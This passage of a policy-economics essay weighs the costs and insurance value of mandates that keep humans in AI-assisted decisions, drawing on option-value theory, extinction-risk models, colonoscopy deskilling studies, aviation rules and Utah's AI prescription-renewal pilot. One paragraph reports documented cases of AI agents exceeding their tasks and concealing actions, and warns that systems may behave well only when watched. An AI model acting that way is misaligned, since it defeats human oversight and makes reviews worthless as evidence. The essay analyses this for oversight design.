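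Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harm is discovered only through use. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a real harm in the first period equals the share of possible users who adopt the technology.

A made-up case shows how much this matters. Suppose an AI system brings $100 million of benefits a year, and there is a 30 percent chance that it also does $350 million of harm a year. Its expected value is a loss of $5 million a year, so without any chance to learn, nobody should use it. The results over two years, ignoring interest, depend on how people learn and whether they can stop:

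| Policy | Expected value over two years |
|---|---|
| Use it fully at once, learn from use, stop if it is harmful | +$65 million |
| Use it fully at once, with no way to stop | −$10 million |
| Start at half scale, learn from use, with no way to reverse that half | +$11 million |
| Wait a year while laboratory tests have a 50 percent chance of revealing any harm | +$32.5 million |

In the first row, the system loses $5 million on average in the first year. The operator then knows whether it is harmful and keeps it only if it is not. In the last row, the operator launches the system in the second year unless the tests have found harm. If the tests were perfect, waiting would be worth $70 million, slightly more than immediate use.

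Many decisions covered by human-role mandates allow a middle course between these assumptions. An insurer can run software on real claims without acting on its answers, then compare them with what staff decided. This reveals ordinary errors without harming claimants, and few human-role mandates would prevent it. But the comparison cannot show how claimants or doctors will behave once they know software makes the decision. Gans makes a similar point about schools and social media, where the effects depend on how people adapt.

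Whether an organisation can stop using AI depends partly on its staff. An insurer that has dismissed its assessors, or let their skills fade, cannot quickly return to human decisions. Keeping some people in practice makes adoption easier to reverse, which in Gans's model is a reason to adopt sooner. A modest requirement to preserve skills could therefore speed up deployment, whereas requiring human review of every case would slow it down.

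In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning that comes both from using a technology and from the passage of time. The regulator does not know how much a firm has learned or how strongly it favours expansion. The regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how fast the firm may scale up and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. This result assumes that expansion is irreversible. It supports gradual deployment, but it does not support a fixed rule that ignores new evidence.

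### Harms that wide use can miss

Wide use quickly reveals harms that are frequent and easy to recognise. Suppose a medical system causes a strange new injury in one patient in 1,000. Doctors have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such injury among 3,000 patients. Suppose instead that the system raises the death rate from a common disease from 50 to 51 per 1,000. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase, researchers would need about 750,000 patients treated with the system and as many treated without it. Releasing the system to everyone at once would supply enough patients treated with it, but researchers would have no one to compare them with.

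Some harms also take years to develop, however many people use the system. A million students could use an AI tutor for a month without revealing what ten years of it would do to their ability to write. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear would take even longer, and people might lose the means to reverse it before the evidence was clear.

The 3/*n* rule also fails when a system behaves differently under observation. The evaluation group METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and tried to conceal something or avoid detection. The list contains only incidents that someone discovered, so it cannot show how often concealment succeeds. If a system behaves well because it can tell that a person will check its work, a million reviewed cases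 are poor evidence of how it will behave without a reviewer. Unannounced audits of unreviewed work would be a better test, provided the system cannot tell which cases the auditors will choose.

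## What paying to keep human control is worth as insurance

Some of the harms people fear from delegating work to AI would be permanent and might go unnoticed until it was too late to go back. Defenders of human-role mandates often describe the cost of keeping people in charge as an insurance premium. They may be making either of two arguments, which support different rules. One is that society should wait until it knows more, and the other is that it should pay to avoid a huge loss even if it learns nothing in the meantime.

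### Option value and insurance

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land. People can develop preserved land later, but they cannot restore the wilderness once it is gone. If they expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone for now has extra value because they can still act on what they learn. This holds even for someone who cares only about the average outcome and not about risk.

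Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion from the case of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Insurance works differently. A household that pays $400 a year to cover a one-in-1,000 chance of losing a $300,000 house is $100 a year worse off on average. It accepts that because losing the house would be a disaster, while $400 is a manageable loss. The household learns nothing by paying, and the policy is just as useful in the tenth year as in the first.

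According to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, waiting has option value only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The OECD also notes that the costs of a policy or investment can be irreversible, as when a firm buys equipment that has only one use. Even when all three conditions hold, waiting is not always better. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument for waiting fails when people are very reluctant to let their well-being vary from one period to the next.

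### A worked example

Suppose a government could let AI take over a whole class of decisions, with a 95 percent chance of a gain of 100 and a 5 percent chance of a permanent loss of 1,000. Waiting a few years would cut the gain to 92.

| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate now | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 | 45 |
| Wait, learn the truth, delegate only if it is safe | 0.95 × 92 | 87.4 |
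| Wait, learn nothing, delegate anyway | 0.95 × 92 − 0.05 × 1,000 | 37.4 |
| Delegate now, if the harm is reversible at a loss of 60 | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 60 | 92 |

A government that looked only at the first row would delegate at once, since 45 is better than nothing, and would make the mistake Henry described. Waiting is worth almost twice as much as delegating now if it reveals the truth, but less if it reveals nothing. If the government could reverse the harm at a loss of 60, delegating now would be better even if waiting were certain to reveal the truth.

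Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes two ways economists measure the value of waiting. One is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait, here 87.4 − 37.4 = 50. The other is the net advantage of waiting over acting now, here 87.4 − 45 = 42.4. The difference of 7.6 is the average cost of the delay.

Real learning is imperfect. Let *p* be the probability that delegation is dangerous, *L* the loss if it is, *c* the part of the gain that waiting gives up, and *d* the probability that waiting reveals a real danger. Waiting pays when

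*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

In the example, *d* must exceed 7.6/50, or about 15 percent. That threshold is low, but it rises quickly as the danger becomes less likely. If *p* is 1 percent, *d* must exceed 79 percent, and if *p* is below about 0.8 percent, even perfect learning does not justify the wait. False alarms also raise the threshold. If a safe system had a 5 percent chance of looking dangerous, and the government then gave it up for good, *d* would have to exceed 24 percent. If people learn about a danger only by using the system, *d* may be close to zero during a wait.

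Someone who dislikes large losses would wait even at a lower *d*. If *d* is 12 percent, waiting is worth 43.4, which is 1.6 less than delegating now, but it cuts the chance of disaster from 5 to 4.4 percent. The 1.6 is a true insurance premium. A permanent ban on delegation would also be insurance, but it would give up 45 on average to remove the risk entirely.

### Lost skills and the cost of going back

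The best-known evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of Polish clinics that had started using AI to highlight suspicious spots. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4 percent of the time before the clinics adopted the technology and 22.4 percent afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

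The study compared two three-month periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, and that the extra workload might have caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) concludes that the evidence for harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

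A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 percent of cases before using AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent after it was gone. Some of these doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the first and last figures were about the same. The experienced doctors' rates were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

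The two results conflict less than they seem to. For all 13 doctors together, the Norwegian data are consistent with anything from a fall of about four points to a small rise, so a true loss of two to four points would fit both studies. The Norwegian trial also excluded the smallest growths. In an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez describes, many of the extra adenomas AI helped doctors find were 5 millimetres or smaller, so if doctors had stopped looking hard for tiny ones, the decline might not show up in Pedersen and colleagues' figures. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

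AI can also be used to teach. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, though their study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, covered only six doctors.

While the AI works, a modest loss of skill matters little. In the randomised trial, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. If doctors gain 14 percentage points with the software and lose six without it, patients are better off on average unless the software is unavailable more than 70 percent of the time. The lost skill matters mainly because it makes it harder to go back to working without AI.

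In the worked example, delegating now beats waiting with perfect learning as long as reversing the harm costs less than 152. If the loss of skills raised that cost from 60 to 200, waiting would be better. But a government could pay to keep the skills by having staff handle a small share of cases without AI. Suppose this lowers the gain from delegation by 2 and keeps the cost of reversal at 60. Delegating now is then worth 0.95 × 98 − 0.05 × 60 = 90.1, which is more than waiting is worth and twice what delegating irreversibly is worth.

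There is much less evidence on whether whole institutions become dependent on AI. The nearest example comes from mortgage lenders, who complained that California's AB 1018 would make them revive manual underwriting. They had an incentive to stress the difficulty, but after nearly three decades of automated underwriting they may have nobody left who can teach the skill. Researchers could measure dependence directly by asking organisations to run for a week without their AI systems and recording how much work they complete and how many mistakes they make.

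### Growth against the risk of extinction

The largest possible loss is human extinction. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, cited in one of the papers below, the median estimate of that risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asked how much of this risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until another year of growth is no longer worth the risk to people's lives. Jones values a year of the average American's life at about six times a year's consumption, or roughly $250,000.

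How long society should use AI depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called *γ*. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and society should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, the well-being that consumption can provide has a ceiling, and society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 percent richer and has run a 4 percent risk of extinction. Both results assume an annual extinction risk of 1 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, society should never start, whichever value of *γ* is right. Jones says he made up both annual risk figures for illustration.

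His richer model has a single, one-time risk of extinction and allows AI to extend life as well as raise incomes. The table gives the highest risk worth taking:

| *γ* | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. But halving the death rate, which would raise life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, justifies a risk of more than a quarter. Longer lives and a lower chance of extinction both save years of life, so a ceiling on the value of wealth does not affect the trade-off between them. Insurance against AI is therefore worth much more if AI will mainly make people richer than if it will also lengthen their lives.

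The model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, and many people would disagree. It also leaves out the option of waiting while AI becomes safer. Houlden (2024) added that option in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, and after a later correction to the code, pausing was best in some cases where it had not been in the original results.

### What a small cut in risk is worth

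A second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), comes closer to pricing an insurance policy. Jones assumes that people will develop AI and asks what they should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita.

In his main case, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He finds that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. This calculation counts only people already alive. He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including a risk anywhere from zero to 2 percent. The best spending level averaged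 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

The same value of life gives a rough test of whether human-role mandates are worth their cost. Estimates of the output the United States could lose to mandates range from about $20 billion to $1.2 trillion a year. Over ten years, the lower figure comes to about $590 per American, which would be worth paying if mandates cut each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by about 0.006 percentage points, or one in 17,000. To justify the higher figure, mandates would have to cut that chance by about 0.35 percentage points.

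Those numbers are small next to a risk of 5 or 10 percent, but a mandate's value as insurance depends on how much it lowers that risk, and nobody has measured that. Requiring a manager to corroborate a dismissal probably doesn't change the chance of extinction. Having people approve each major step in building a more capable model could change it far more, while reserving very little work for people. Ordinary mandates might matter if gradual disempowerment is a serious danger, but they would have to preserve real influence, not just jobs.

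### How long to wait

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is much less favourable to waiting. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped draw attention to the dangers of AI, considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would raise this to 1,400 by keeping them as healthy as 20-year-olds. If the choice is between launching it now and never, launching gives people more years on average unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

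The more useful model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let *p*₀ be the risk today, *r* the rate at which it falls, *m*₀ the annual death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after it. The best time to launch is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln(*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)),

or immediately if this is negative. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the formula gives these waits:

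| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

The wait should be longest when safety research works at a moderate speed, because waiting is pointless if the research achieves almost nothing and a short wait is enough if it works very fast.

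If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, a society that waits should launch when the risk reaches about 19 percent. Waiting another year would then cut the risk by roughly 2 percentage points, but in the model 2.5 percent of people would die during that year. That death rate is too high for a short wait. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day, which is only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. At that rate, the formula gives a launch threshold of about 6 percent risk, which would rise as the people alive today grew older.

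Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once developers have the finished system to study. When the model includes this speed-up, the best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. If developers can also test the system, they should launch sooner when it passes and later when it fails. This favours a pause late in development over broad restrictions now. Bostrom also warns that if an early pause seems pointless, people could become unwilling to pause when it matters.

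The results depend heavily on whose interests count. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, and said he was working out what one moral view implies rather than endorsing it. Another commenter complained that the main models ignore other ways of extending life, and Bostrom accepted that better longevity medicine would justify longer waits. A third thought the worst outcome is permanent domination by whoever controls the AI, rather than death. The models leave out that possibility.

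### When the loss is huge but very unlikely

Critics of the insurance argument say that it can justify anything, because anyone can imagine a larger disaster. If the 5 percent chance of losing 1,000 in the worked example became a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion, the average loss would rise from 50 to 1,000. By the same reasoning, the government should then give up the entire gain of 100 to avoid a danger that almost certainly does not exist.

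Capping the loss prevents this. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so removing a one-in-a-million chance of their deaths is worth at most $3.4 billion. In Jones's main case, the best level of spending falls to zero if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. But the cap disappears if all future generations count as much as people alive now. In the richer model from his 2023 paper, the acceptable risk then falls towards zero unless AI also extends life.

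If tiny chances of catastrophe count against delegating work to AI, they must count against mandates too. A mandate might delay AI just long enough that it fails to prevent a pandemic that kills everyone. A defender of a mandate therefore has to explain how it would lower the risk, and give some reason to think that this effect is larger than the danger of delay.

### Delay has permanent victims too

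Arrow and Fisher's argument for preserving land depends on people being able to develop it later. But delay can also cause irreversible losses, as when a patient dies while a treatment waits for approval. When both choices cause irreversible losses, irreversibility alone doesn't favour either, so the decision depends on how large and how likely the losses are.

The worked example gives the loss from delay as an average of 8, which can hide whether that loss is reversible. A society can earn back lost money but not lost lives, so someone who especially fears irreversible losses should also fear deaths caused by delay. This objection is strongest in medicine, where delay can kill, and weakest for decisions such as hiring, where an applicant loses little by waiting an extra week for a person's answer.

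### Insurance that does not pay out

A mandate protects people only if the person in the required role can notice the disaster and stop it. Suppose the government delegates now but keeps a reviewer who lowers the gain from 100 to 92 and would stop the disaster with probability *k*. The calculation is the same as for waiting, so the reviewer is worth having if *k* exceeds about 15 percent. If the reviewer approves everything, *k* is zero, and the public gives up 7.6 on average for no protection. The public may also be less careful because it believes it is protected.

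Bostrom calls this outcome "safety theater" and warns that box-ticking can crowd out real work on risk. Protection that reduces the gain less can be worthwhile even if it prevents fewer disasters. An off switch and a team trained to use it might lower the gain by only 1, and would then be worth having if they stopped 2 percent of disasters. A government could check whether they work by holding unannounced drills.

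### Rivals who do not wait

Waiting also protects a country less if others go ahead. Let *q* be the probability that a rival causes the same disaster whatever the country does. Waiting then prevents only 1 − *q* of the disasters that it reveals, so *d* × (1 − *q*) must exceed 15 percent for waiting to be worthwhile. If *q* is one half, *d* must exceed 30 percent, and if *q* is above 85 percent, no value of *d* is high enough. Bostrom adds that a pause could push development towards less scrupulous developers or into secret programmes, which would raise the risk of disaster.

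A company that is ahead of its rivals can pause until they catch up, but Bostrom puts the leader's current advantage at a few months. For a longer pause, rivals would have to agree to stop too and let inspectors verify that they had.

This objection applies to disasters that cross borders, such as the escape of a dangerous model. It is much weaker against mandates for hospitals, benefits offices and courts. If a country's caseworkers forget how to judge a claim, or faulty software cuts off benefits to a million families, the harm falls mostly on that country. A country can insure itself against those losses whether or not its rivals do the same, although its firms may still lose business to foreign competitors that don't pay for the same protection.

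## Mandates that expire or loosen with evidence

A human-role mandate meant as insurance is worth keeping only while the danger lasts, but it normally stays in force until a legislature repeals it, and the people who gain from it will fight repeal. Legislators can plan for this with a sunset clause or a performance trigger. A sunset clause makes a rule lapse on a set date unless they renew it, so it forces a decision even if nobody has learned anything by then. A performance trigger loosens or tightens a rule when measured results cross a threshold, such as a certain rate of serious errors, so it works only if somebody collects the evidence.

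### Laws with an expiry date

In 1976 Colorado passed a law that would close many of its regulatory agencies, including licensing boards, unless the legislature voted to keep them. Most other states copied it within about five years. Because licensing boards reserve tasks for the people they license, these laws are a close precedent for a human-role mandate with a sunset clause, but they achieved little. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons, in *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (2015), found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation.

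The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás compared temporary laws in the United States and Europe in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) and found that legislatures often renew them without serious review. Temporary laws can also last for decades. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times, and made it permanent in 2015. Ranchordás distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws, which apply a rule to a limited group for a limited time so that lawmakers can evaluate the results before extending the rule to everyone.

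Jacob Gersen is more optimistic in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). He argues that when lawmakers know little about a new risk, an expiry date lets them act now and decide again once they know more. This is the option-value argument applied to legislation, and it fails if legislators renew the law without looking at the evidence.

It also matters whether the mandate or an exemption from it expires. When a mandate lapses, AI may do the task unless the legislature acts, but when an exemption lapses, the human role returns unless somebody acts. Legislatures are slow, so the side that needs a vote is at a disadvantage.

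### Two engines and one pilot

Aviation has used a performance trigger for four decades. From 1953, American rules kept two-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, at the speed they could fly on one engine. Jet engines proved far more reliable than the piston engines the rule was written for, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. The longer limits depended on the engines' record across all airlines. The standard was at most 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for the 120-minute limit and 0.02 for the 180-minute limit.

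At that rate, a twin-engine plane has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of losing an engine on an eight-hour flight. The chance that the other engine then fails during a three-hour diversion is 6 in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both happen on about one flight in 50 million. Regulators could never have measured the rate of such a rare event directly, but they could count single shutdowns, which are much more common and usually harmless.

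Both engines can fail from the same cause. In 2001 an Air Transat airliner leaked fuel over the Atlantic, lost both engines and glided to the Azores. The rules therefore also cover shared causes, for example by restricting the same mechanic from working on both engines during one visit. Regulators can also tighten the limit. In 2018, after compressor blades cracked in some Rolls-Royce engines, the FAA cut the limit for the Boeing 787s that used them from 330 minutes to 140.

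Proposals to fly with fewer pilots have gone differently. Manufacturers want to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. A 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could show that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The lone pilot might fall ill or asleep, the resting pilot might wake too groggy to help, and neither would be checking the other's work.

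Airlines record every engine shutdown, but they seldom record the mistakes that one pilot corrects for another. Without that record, regulators cannot set a threshold that would show when the second pilot is no longer necessary. The two-pilot rule may well be right, but a mandate can also stay in place because nobody measures what the required person contributes. Researchers could start by counting pilots' corrections of each other on ordinary flights and in simulators.

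### Utah's waiver for prescription renewals

Utah is now testing a similar approach in medicine. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules for a company to find out whether the rules should change. The law behind the programme also has a sunset clause, according to Counsel Stack's *Utah Statutes* (2024). In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a telehealth company, whose AI prescription renewal service opened the following January. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the Utah Department of Commerce called Doctronic the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills.

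To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and sends a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, symptoms and recent tests. It then either sends a pharmacy a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or refers the patient to a doctor. The approved list began with 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The software may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose. Patients and pharmacists can always ask for a doctor.

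Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of doctor review for prescription renewals issued by software. Doctors approve every renewal in advance for the first 250 patients. For the next 1,000, the software issues renewals by itself and doctors review all of them afterwards. After that, doctors review 5 to 10 percent each month. The agreement's regulatory waiver lasts 12 months, and either side can end it at any time.

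Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check on 10 percent of cases, followed by random sampling. That would be much lighter than the check the signed agreement requires. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since made the second phase harder to reach. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says doctors must now review 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance, and the office must approve the move.

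The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had begun, and on 20 April called for its immediate suspension. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, said members had in effect been told "you don't have a say in it". According to the same report, none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor.

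State officials refused the next day. Their reply, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), acknowledged that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, but pointed out that the board's role was advisory. The officials wrote that medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch and that doctors were still approving every renewal. That was a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it did not settle the board's larger concern about whether the software should later work without advance approval.

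The objections led to changes. The office set up a working group with the board and removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache drug. In a May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) also proposed extra screening for patients on blood thinners and wanted Doctronic to drop a clause saying it could not be liable for malpractice. Another clause capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A doctor's name appears on every renewal, even in phases when no doctor sees it first, so without those changes the doctor could have become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

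Doctronic's initial 12 months ended in October 2026. Continuing the pilot required a new decision by the office, which did not announce one in its FAQ. The wider programme has kept growing. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla Health is now allowed to use AI to issue first prescriptions for mild acne, in a pilot that runs until October 2027. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

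State officials cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs FDA review. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### What the first five months measured

In its first five months, Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91 percent of the time. In the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors judged 31 percent of the clinical referrals overly cautious. The state welcomed that caution in a new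 system and saw no urgent need to reduce it.

A second doctor reviewed the cases the first had questioned, and at least one of the two approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals. Out of 1,000 requests, the software would have recommended 720 renewals. The first doctor would have questioned about 65 of those, and the second would have approved about 43 of the 65, leaving 22 that neither approved.

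The 97 percent figure favors the software because only cases the first doctor questioned got a second review. A second doctor might have objected to some renewals that the first had approved. The choice of figure could decide whether a system advances. The state's agreement with Doctronic uses the rate at which doctors agree with the software as a benchmark but sets no minimum, while the state's newer pilots for diagnosis and treatment require at least 95 percent. Doctronic would meet that minimum with the 97 percent figure but not with the first one.

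Doctors themselves may manage only about 91 percent. According to *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. Many doctors might therefore also miss the 95 percent pass mark for renewals.

All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, which wants the software to advance, and they knew what the software had recommended. The state has since begun an independent review. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, at about three months the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits. Most measures of benefit were due in later phases. The early results suggest that the software behaves like Doctronic's doctors, but they don't show whether patients took their medicine more regularly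 or became healthier.

### Choosing the test

A regulator could measure safety better by counting serious errors than by relying on agreement rates. Such errors include a missed drug interaction or a renewal that a recent test result should have stopped. Like engine shutdowns, they are more common than deaths and come before them. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, told the Utah board that agreement alone does not establish safety. It wants tests for missed problems, wrongful refusals and worse results among disadvantaged patients.

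A fair test would also compare the software with the care patients would otherwise get. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its May memo that doctors covering for a colleague often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency 30-day supply of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. The office also cited an estimate that 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so some patients might otherwise get no renewal at all. But it conceded that a full medical record matters most in long-term treatment, the kind Doctronic handles. Independent doctors could settle much of the comparison by judging a mixture of AI and ordinary renewals without knowing which were which.

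The regulator then has to decide how many cases are enough. By the 3/*n* rule, about 3,000 reviewed cases without a serious error would show that the serious-error rate is below one per 1,000. If doctors review only a 10 percent sample, the system must issue 30,000 renewals to supply those cases. If the true rate were one per 1,000, about 30 of those renewals would contain a serious error, and about 27 of those 30 would go unreviewed.

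The first phase of the original agreement was much too short for that standard. Even with no serious errors, 250 cases could only show that the error rate was below 1.2 percent. The first two phases together, at one renewal per patient, could only show a rate below 0.24 percent. If the new medicine groups match the nine classes on the original drug list, the first phase will now cover at least 2,250 prescriptions, enough to show an overall rate below about 0.13 percent, but still only a rate below 1.2 percent for any single group. At five minutes each, reviewing 3,000 renewals before they go out would take 250 hours of doctors' time, which is little if the software will go on to handle hundreds of thousands.

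A rule that allows no errors will also reject some good systems. A system that averages one serious error per 10,000 cases has only a 74 percent chance of completing a 3,000-case test without one. Extending the test to about 4,700 cases and allowing one error gives the same protection against bad systems and raises this system's chance of passing to 92 percent.

When the evidence is thin, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The American College of Physicians wants doctors to keep approving renewals until independent evidence shows that the software is safe, effective and fair. Utah asks for less proof but also puts the burden on the company, which cannot advance if it misses a benchmark. Where a delay does more harm than an error, a legislature might reasonably require the mandate's defenders instead to show every few years that the required person still prevents enough errors.

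A sound trigger must also be able to restore the human role. In Utah's newer treatment pilots, the company must report a severe injury or critical system failure within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to approving every prescription. That works for harms that people notice, but to catch a gradual rise in errors, a regulator also needs an error-rate threshold for the sampled cases.

Imagine a service that issues 5,000 renewals a month, of which doctors check 500. If any serious error in the sample restored full review, a system with an acceptable rate of one serious error per 1,000 renewals would trigger it unnecessarily in 39 percent of months. Requiring three errors would reduce that to about 1.4 percent. If a faulty update raised the rate to one per 100, the three-error rule would restore full review within a month 88 percent of the time, but about 50 patients would receive a seriously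 wrong renewal in that month. The company would also need doctors ready to take over, and reviewing 5,000 renewals at five minutes each would occupy about three of them full time.

Updates weaken the evidence here, as they do for automated cars. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after learning where it had been too cautious. The health-law scholar Michelle Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. She also argued in her March commentary, summarised in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks. An error rate for renewals would not measure the harm from losing those visits.

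### Many systems, each of which passes

The main limit of a performance trigger is that it tests one system at a time. Utah had about 40 new pilot proposals to consider, and each might deserve approval. But the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe comes from all the replacements together. If a benefits agency has 20 kinds of decision and AI passes a fair test for each, the agency can end up with no official deciding anything without any trigger having fired.

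A legislature could add triggers based on the total share of decisions that AI makes. For example, once AI made 60 percent of an agency's decisions on its own, further approvals might have to wait until the agency had run for a week without AI or the legislature had voted to continue. A separate limit on the share of decisions that any one model makes would reduce the risk of a single fault affecting everyone.

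Good totals are hard to choose. A thousand decisions about filing dates matter less to people's influence than one decision to arrest a protester, so a simple count could miss most of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. A limit within one agency also does nothing about the economy as a whole, where better warning signs might be workers' share of income or the share of tax revenue that comes from them. By the time those figures moved, the change could be hard to reverse.

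A cap can also protect the first companies to enter the market. Under the Washington bill's limit of 800 driverless cars, four companies with full fleets would have left no room for a fifth, even if its cars were safer. Regulators could reduce this problem by letting approvals expire and making companies compete for them again. But a company that might lose its approval in two years has less reason to invest in doing the job well.

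### Lobbying over the renewal date

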